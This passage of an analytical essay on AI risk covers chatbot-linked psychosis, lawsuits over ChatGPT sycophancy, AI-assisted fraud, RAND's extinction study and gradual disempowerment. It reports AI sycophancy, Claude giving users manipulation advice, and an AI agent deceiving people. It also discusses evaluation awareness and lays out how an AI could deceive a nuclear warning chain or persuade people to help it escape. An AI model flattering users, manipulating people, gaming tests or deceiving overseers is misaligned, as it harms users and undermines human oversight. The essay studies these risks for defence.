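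The true number could easily be higher, because a case counts only if somebody mentioned the chatbot and a clinician wrote it down. The 0.013% figure is a share of all patients in mental health care, most of whom have never had psychosis, so the share among patients with psychosis must be larger.

Of the 28 cases, 24 date from after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. That fits the theory that this model was unusually harmful, but the timing could also reflect that far more people were using chatbots by then and doctors had begun to hear about the problem. Seventeen of the patients were having their first psychotic episode. This may be because chatbots are most dangerous early in an illness, or because first episodes tend to happen to young adults, who use chatbots a lot.

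Individual cases show more clearly how the harm might happen. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who came to a London emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. The doctors attributed the episode to drugs or other substances. But his chatbot appeared to have supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice, which gave him a reason to distrust the people treating him.

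OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning, and 0.15% may be unusually attached to ChatGPT. Among 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two.

Those totals are alarming, but many of the people they count would be in distress even without ChatGPT, and some were flagged by mistake. Suppose two in every 10,000 users are psychotic or manic, and the detection system flags both but also wrongly flags five others. It would report seven in 10,000, or 0.07%, and most of the people it flagged would have neither condition. OpenAI warns of this problem but does not say how large it is.

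*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, concludes that the reports so far cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. That seems right, although the logs make it hard to believe that constant agreement does deluded people no harm. Nobody could ethically assign patients to a flattering chatbot to find out. But OpenAI released and withdrew the most sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days, and it could get much better evidence than a count of cases by checking whether signs of crisis among users rose and fell over the same days.

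### What the American states allege

Courts will soon have to consider whether chatbots caused harm. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. Florida had sued in June, and dozens of private lawsuits are under way.

The states' main charge is that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and promoted or failed to discourage suicide and violence (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They present its sycophancy and its imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company intended to manipulate users and make them dependent. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. Arizona adds that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding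 in parents, friends or the authorities (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

OpenAI answers that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT. These include parental controls, break reminders and a version for teenagers introduced in August, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The company concedes that no system can be perfect and says it wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. It also told Levy that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information or other productive purposes.

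An average of 15 minutes a day is weak evidence about the teenagers the states are worried about. If one in 100 spent five hours a day on ChatGPT and the rest spent 12 minutes, the average would still be under 15 minutes.

No court has ruled on these allegations. The claim about intent matters most here. The states say the company made its product agreeable in order to hook people, while OpenAI's account of April 2025 says it did so by accident and reversed the change within days. These accounts could both be true of different decisions. If the states are right, the company used the chatbot to manipulate people.

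### People who use AI to manipulate others

In many cases the manipulator is clearly the person using the chatbot, and some of these people are ordinary customers. Sharma and colleagues found users who had Claude write every message they sent to someone they were courting. Claude also told them to wait three or four hours before replying and gave them advice on psychological manipulation. The researchers counted these users as giving up control of their own lives, but the people receiving the messages may have been worse off.

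Fraud is more serious. In February 2024, Hong Kong police said that an employee of a multinational company had paid criminals about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated fakes of his chief financial officer and several colleagues. The case resembles the story of the data centre technician, except that the AI had no motive of its own and was used by criminals with an ordinary one.

AI also changes which frauds are worth attempting. Suppose that a romance scam takes 40 hours of chatting per target, that the person chatting is paid $5 an hour, and that one target in 100 eventually sends $10,000. Each target brings in $100 on average but costs $200, so the scam loses money. If an AI can do the chatting for $2, the scam makes $98 per target. Cheaper conversation therefore endangers people whom criminals would previously have ignored.

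Nobody has a good estimate of how much fraud now involves AI. Victims often can't tell whether a person or a program wrote to them, and many never report the crime. Studies of chatbot conversations don't provide one either, because criminals can use models that no company monitors, and Sharma and colleagues excluded conversations in which the user had malicious intentions.

Researchers know more about political manipulation, which has so far fallen well short of the common fear that cheap text and fake video would overwhelm elections. The propaganda operations in OpenAI's first report and the chatbots that texted American voters in 2026 both had little reach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that the use of AI for manipulation was documented but not yet widespread. AI has helped fraud more visibly, which makes sense because a fraudster needs only a few victims. The evidence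 is obviously biased, though, because investigators describe only the operations they caught.

### A problem that both sides expected

Critics of the catastrophe argument can say that they predicted this kind of harm. It came from companies that wanted satisfied customers and criminals who wanted money, and it did not require an AI with a goal of its own. The remedies are also familiar: better testing, public pressure, lawsuits and the withdrawal of faulty products.

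Some evidence suggests that the remedies work. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models for habits such as flattering users, offering to replace human company or failing to mention that they are AIs. On messages chosen to provoke these habits, xAI's Grok went from the worst result (67% of checks failed) to the best (14%) in 19 months. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, came second. Both also did best on longer conversations that the researchers had kept secret, so they had not merely learned the published questions.

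But the improvement is uneven. Anthropic's Claude Opus models stayed at around 30% between February and September 2026, and the openly available models stayed near 60%. Letting models reason longer before answering did not help. Even Grok failed more than half of the checks on whether it would disclose that it was an AI to a user who seemed to think it was a person. Greater intelligence evidently does not remove these behaviors, and companies have to deliberately train models to avoid them.

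Those who fear a catastrophe see the same cases as examples of step 1 of the argument, in which developers reward one thing and get another. The model learned to influence people in ways that its developers say they did not want, the tests missed this, and the users who tried the model approved of it. The same thing could happen to the people who oversee AI. An engineer who asks a model whether its safety tests look sound may, like other users, prefer to hear yes.

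This is fair, but it supports only a weak version of step 1 and doesn't support step 2. A sycophantic chatbot strengthens whatever each user already believes, so different users end up with different convictions and aren't steered towards any particular goal. An AI that needed a firewall opened would have to get a particular person to do a particular thing, often against that person's inclinations. Sycophancy gives an AI little practice at that, although it could make people more willing to do what a chatbot suggests, and some of Claude's users were already asking it whether to shower or eat first.

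The harms are also far below the scale of a catastrophe. They are serious and sometimes fatal, but they affect separate people for separate reasons. If they ever added up to a lasting loss of human control, it would probably happen through gradual disempowerment, with people handing over one decision after another.

The GPT-4o case should still worry the critics, because OpenAI's update introduced the same fault across one of the world's most widely used chatbots in two days. Human flatterers can each work on only a few people at a time, and their faults differ. Users noticed the update's fault over a weekend because it was obvious, but a subtler one could have spread just as quickly and stayed much longer.

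## Scenario studies and historical cases of how harm becomes catastrophic

Chatbots have mostly harmed people one at a time. Step 6 of the argument is true only if the actions of persuaded people lead to mass death or a lasting loss of human control, and everyone who could prevent that fails. The technician at the data centre only let a copy of an AI onto outside machines, and much more would have to go wrong before that copy could kill millions of people.

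### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025, researchers at RAND, an American think tank, studied whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try to. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it.

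They concluded that nuclear weapons would not be enough to kill everyone. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

The team found disease harder to dismiss, because a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. But an illness that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. Some communities would also isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find and kill them at a time when there might be nobody left to run the power stations it depended on. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the full report as saying of this scenario that "we cannot rule out the possibility".

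The third scenario was deliberate heating of the planet. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic made each year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The team accepted that this was a real extinction threat and might refute their hypothesis, but they could not see what AI would add to it.

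RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping it and hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it. RAND therefore agrees with the catastrophe argument that an AI would need people's help, but considers that help only one of several requirements.

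Vermeer does not think the remaining risk justifies halting AI development, because people would lose too many benefits. He recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, watching more closely for pandemics and investing in AI safety research.

The main weakness of RAND's study is its high threshold for a disaster. A plague that left 800,000 people alive would not count. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. An AI that took control this way could decide later what to do with the survivors.

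The Observatory is right about the standard, but Rotterdam is a poor model of an AI takeover. German troops were already deep inside the country, and the threat to bomb more cities was believable. Dutch officials then kept the country running for the occupiers. The occupation ended after five years because other countries were still fighting. An AI would need an army of its own, or people willing to act as one, and it would have to win nearly everywhere.

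The Observatory also objects that RAND considered only three methods and that nobody can predict what a much cleverer AI would do. Both points are true, but they don't make the risk any larger, because nobody can say how likely a method is to work if nobody can describe it.

### A false alarm, link by link

RAND looked at three ways AI might lead to nuclear war. A government could give AI a role in launch decisions, an AI could seize control of the weapons, or it could deceive the people who control them. The deception could be "soft", such as messages persuading leaders that a rival is about to attack, or "hard", such as faked technical data.

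An AI that made one nuclear power's computers falsely report an attack by another would still have to get past at least five groups of people.

| Who they are | What they would have to believe | What might stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Officers watching the early-warning system | The missiles on the screen are real | Satellites and ground radar detect missiles in different ways, and both should show them |
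| Senior commanders | An attack now makes sense | Intelligence about the rival's forces, and a direct line to its government |
| The leader's advisers | Waiting is worse than striking back | Submarines at sea would survive an attack, so there is time to wait |
| The leader | The advisers are right | Very little in some countries; an American president can order a launch alone |
| Launch crews | The order is genuine | Codes, and rules that require two people to act together |

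The check on the launch crews is weaker than it looks, because the codes confirm that the leader gave the order but not that the leader had a good reason to.

If the AI had a 10% chance of fooling each of the first four people, and each judged independently, it would fool all four once in 10,000 attempts. But a commander who hears from trained officers that missiles are coming has more reason to believe it than the officers did. If the chance is 10% for the officers and 50% for each of the other three, the AI fools all four once in 80 attempts.

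Past false alarms of nuclear attack suggest that independent evidence matters most. In 1979, a training scenario got into the live American warning system, but officers found that the satellites and radars had detected nothing. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve many more missiles and partly because ground radar had not confirmed the report. Neither case involved a deceiver, who would have tried to corrupt both the warning and the evidence used to check it.

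AI advisers could make this easier. Experts at RAND's earlier workshops on AI and nuclear war discussed an AI that advised people on escalation but had no connection to the launchers. If one model summarised the radar data for the officers, the intelligence for the commanders and the options for the president, one lie or mistake could reach all of them, and they would think they had three sources. AI might also make warnings more trustworthy. In a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) list improved confidence in warnings as one opportunity from new commercial technology and new pathways to nuclear use as one risk.

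A misaligned AI would also need a reason to start a nuclear war, which would wreck the power stations and chip factories it depended on. An AI with long-term plans should therefore avoid starting one until it could manage without people. An AI that cared only about its current task might not mind the damage, but a nuclear war would help with very few tasks.

### Conquerors, demagogues and cult leaders

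People who fear an AI takeover often mention Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico in 1519 with around 500 soldiers and had conquered the Aztec empire by 1521. They argue that if a few hundred men could do that with better weapons and a talent for intrigue, a superhuman AI could conquer humanity.

Cortés took the Aztec capital with tens of thousands of local allies, not just a few hundred men. The allies made up most of his army, and many came from Tlaxcala, which had been at war with the Aztecs for generations. Smallpox had also swept through the city and killed an emperor. Cortés was very good at using the Tlaxcalans' hatred of the Aztecs, but they had hated the Aztecs long before he arrived.

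He is also famous because he won. Pánfilo de Narváez, who is rarely cited in arguments about AI, had similar weapons when he landed in Florida in 1528. He led about 300 men inland, and only four of them reached Mexico, eight years later.

Adolf Hitler's career is more informative, because the speaker stayed the same while his circumstances changed. His party won 2.6% of the vote in 1928, when the German economy was doing fairly well, and 37% in July 1932, when more than 5 million people were out of work. Even then it had no majority, and he became chancellor because President Hindenburg appointed him, on the advice of conservative politicians who thought they could control him. Persuasion mattered a great deal, but it needed a crisis and the help of people who already had power. An AI trying to persuade people would probably also have the most success in a country that was already in trouble.

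A failed AI takeover would protect people from later attempts only if they responded to it, and Hitler's first attempt to take power shows that they may not. He tried to seize power by force in Munich in 1923 and failed, but a sympathetic court gave him a short sentence, and he was free again within about a year.

Cult leaders have influenced far fewer people, but led them to far more extreme acts. More than 900 people died at Jim Jones's settlement in Guyana in 1978, most of them from poison. Some took it on his orders, while others, including hundreds of children, had no real choice. Jones had spent years separating his followers from anyone who might disagree with him. He also took away their passports and posted armed guards. An AI companion could spend as many hours with a person as Jones did, but it couldn't confiscate their passport or physically stop them from leaving.

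The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the most worrying case for step 6. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, persuaded trained scientists to help him commit mass murder. In 1995, members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. The cult had also tried to use biological weapons but killed no one with them. Asahara had willing helpers and plenty of money but lacked technical competence, which AI might be able to supply.

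### Catastrophes that need no scheming AI

In a case like Aum's, people already have the motive, and AI supplies only the skill. Whether this is enough depends partly on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn in a laboratory and can't easily get from reading. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Among their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. This is limited evidence about biology, since making a bomb is a different task from growing a virus, but it shows that a determined person can get further than experts might expect.

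Kapoor and Narayanan are less worried about this. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that an attacker still needs materials and specialised equipment as well as know-how. They say governments can intervene at each point, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA more carefully. These measures would also work against a misaligned AI that had hired someone to place the order.

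Accidents do not require a motive. RAND (2026) warns that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent part of life as companies and governments build AI agents into complex systems. Most accidents stay small because somebody can undo them. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, American share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour. Automated trading probably played a part. Exchanges cancelled some of the trades, and regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices fall too fast. An equally quick mistake in a nuclear warning system could be catastrophic, because nobody can call back a missile after launch.

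A catastrophe could also happen when nobody misuses AI and it works as designed. Writers for Lawfare argue that analysts should look at these "structural" risks too, in which AI changes the conditions under which people make decisions. For example, if AI helped two rivals find each other's hidden missiles, both would have a reason to fire first.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, the most ambitious account of a structural risk, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose control of society even if no AI seeks power and there is no sudden jump in what AI can do.

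Today, they say, the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy. These systems also need people to function, so they have to keep people alive, reasonably healthy and willing to cooperate. We rarely notice the second reason because it has always been there. If AI takes over the work, the second reason will disappear, and people will also find it harder to steer these systems.

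American workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Companies produce what people want because people can pay for it, mostly with money they earn doing work that companies need. If AI becomes better and cheaper at nearly everything, companies that keep employing people will lose out to those that don't. Money will then go mostly to whoever owns the AI, and the economy will increasingly produce things like data centres, though official growth figures could stay high throughout.

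Culture has depended on people in a similar way. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, which limited how harmful ideas could become. Once AI writes, recommends and even reads much of what circulates, an idea can spread even if it harms people. Harmful ideas could also arrive too fast for people to learn to resist them, as they slowly learned to recognise spam.

Governments need citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to one funded by oil, which can listen less to its people because it doesn't need their taxes. Police and soldiers can refuse to attack a crowd, which has limited what rulers could do, but automated forces might never refuse.

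A company that replaces its workers with AI gets richer and can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, which makes it easier to replace more workers. That spending can also make it less likely that each system will correct the others, as we might hope, with voters taxing the AI companies or public opinion shaming them.

Fixing one system can also weaken another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a comfortable income. This prevents hunger, but people now depend on the government for their living, and it no longer needs their taxes. If a later government halves the payments, people without jobs can't strike to protest the cut.

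A simple calculation shows how much these links matter. Suppose AI directly reduces people's influence in each of the three systems by ten points out of 100, and each point lost in one system reduces their influence in each of the other two by 0.4 points. The first round of losses is ten points per system. The second is eight, because each system loses four points for the ten lost in each of the other two. The third is 6.4, and so on, until the total loss approaches 50 points in every system. If each link were 0.5 instead of 0.4, every round would take another ten points per system, and people would end up with no influence.

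Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people live well but no longer decide anything important, and a worse one, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford basic necessities. Manipulative AI could speed up either outcome, but neither requires it.

Their proposed remedies include measuring AI's share of the economy and of major corporate decisions, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue, and building AI delegates that represent people's interests. They admit that countries which restrict AI may fall behind those that don't, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise places most of the safeguards in how society absorbs AI and provides for people's needs, rather than in the models.

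Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in this story hardly fight back. Their society slides towards disaster and every feedback makes things worse, whereas in real history people organise, strike and change governments. He also thinks people will react to what they expect AI to do, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. The most serious disruption might therefore come from conflict over AI before the technology is ready to replace anyone.

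Resistance could greatly reduce the loss in the calculation above. If people won back 0.3 points for every point they lost, each round would be half the size of the one before, and the total loss would be 20 points instead of 50. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that a government with AI surveillance and automated police might break up protests before they had any effect. In that case, people would have to resist while the economy and the army still needed them. Jedlička's objection is a good reason to doubt that the slide would be smooth, but the conflict he expects could itself be dangerous.

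### Is AI a normal technology?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will take over so much of society so soon. In *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products and getting people to use the products. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen. Electric power took about 40 years to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

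Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. Epic, a hospital software company, made a tool to predict sepsis that seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to be cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect people and organisations to stay in control, and a growing share of people's work to be controlling AI.

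"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment "(by far) the most speculative" of the risks it discusses. It argues that an AI would have to prove itself in minor jobs before anyone gave it an important one, and that an AI that took instructions too literally would fail early on. One reader, in notes on the annotation site Hypothesis, replied that an advanced AI might persuade its way into the important job. Evaluation awareness is another problem for the argument, because an AI that behaves well whenever it suspects it is being tested could pass all the early tests.

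Other critics reject more of the essay. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of its claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that controlling AI is enough without aligning it. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, but argues that this doesn't imply AI is like earlier technologies.

Slow adoption is a good reason to expect gradual disempowerment to take decades rather than years, giving people time to resist. It protects much less against the other routes. The agents that attacked outsiders in July 2026 were taking part in a test, and no hospital or bank had to adopt them first. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their later essay that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption".

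They propose to counter misuse through resilience, which means making society better able to withstand attacks from any source. They argue that restricting access to dangerous models will delay misuse by only a few months, because freely available models soon catch up. They also admit that the American government has so far done little to build resilience. This proposal should appeal even to people who disagree with them about misalignment, because well-defended hospitals and power grids would be harder for anyone to attack, including an AI.

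### Who benefits from talk of superintelligence?

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, criticises the political effects of the catastrophe story. He argues that technology executives gain from warning about a godlike AI while racing to build it, because the warnings make their companies look immensely valuable and make the executives look like the only people who can keep everyone safe. Meanwhile, he argues, the public pays less attention to people whom AI already affects, such as warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm controls.

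O'Sullivan's best example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, over concerns about his candour. Staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within days. O'Sullivan concludes that the company put business ahead of its professed goal of saving humanity as soon as the two conflicted.

He may be right about the executives, but a warning that serves powerful people can still be true. Yudkowsky and Soares, who have no AI to sell, give a stronger version of the warning and want development to stop. O'Sullivan also complained that Britain's efforts, now part of the AI Security Institute, focused on extreme and hypothetical risks. In July 2026, about seven months after his essay, the institute recorded an AI agent deceiving real people.

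O'Sullivan's argument works better as a reason to distrust companies' forecasts and have someone else check their safety claims. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, hold a milder view. They take long-term risks seriously, but think superintelligence gets too much attention when highly capable models already need governing. Concern about gradual disempowerment doesn't require choosing between present and future harms, because its early stages would be familiar problems such as lost jobs and corporate lobbying.

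### Comparing the routes

| Route | Motive required | Ability required | Warning signs | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation by a misaligned AI | The AI has conflicting aims, or a task that deception helps with | Fooling the right people for long enough | Unprompted deception; AIs copying themselves without permission | Checks that one deceived person cannot override |
| Misuse by people | Someone wants to cause mass harm | Supplying skills that the person lacks | Suspicious orders for materials; amateurs carrying out expert attacks | Control of materials and equipment; stronger defences |
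| Accidents in critical systems | None | Enough control or influence to do damage by mistake | Near misses; many institutions relying on one model | Independent confirmation before any irreversible act |
| Gradual disempowerment | Ordinary wishes for profit, convenience and security | Doing most work better or more cheaply than people | Wages falling as a share of income; decisions that nobody can explain | Laws that preserve people's income, votes and power to refuse |

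Misuse and accidents depend least on anything new, because murderous people and faulty software already exist. Manipulation by a misaligned AI requires the most unusual motive. Gradual disempowerment could happen without one, but AI would have to replace people in far more kinds of work than it has so far.

Governments have only begun to prepare for the first route. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* describes such incidents as increasingly plausible and says nobody has yet dealt with the risk. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND ran the scenario only four times, so it is more useful for finding gaps in the government's plans than for predicting how a real crisis would go.

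The routes can also combine. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* argues that AI is changing how global risks emerge, spread and interact. In the false-alarm scenario, a government afraid of falling behind its rival might replace most of its warning officers with AI, which would be a small case of gradual disempowerment. If an AI adviser then told a frightened leader what he already believed, a terrorist group or a misaligned AI would need to fake much less evidence to start a war.

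Gradual disempowerment could make manipulation easier in general. Step 6 is hard to satisfy largely because many people can refuse to go along with a plan, and replacing officials and soldiers with AI reduces the number of people who must be fooled.

### What experts worry about most

Experts disagree widely about these risks. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, who reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, say it is highly contested whether AI could escape human control. Vermeer notes that forecasters often put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10%.

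In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Respondents also rated how much concern various scenarios deserved. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, and large-scale manipulation of public opinion ranked second, with 79%. The figure was 73% both for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, and for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people.

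These researchers evidently take manipulation seriously, but they answered before AI agents could do much. They also rated how much concern each scenario deserved, not how likely it was to end in catastrophe, so a common, moderately harmful problem such as fake videos could rank above a rare disaster.
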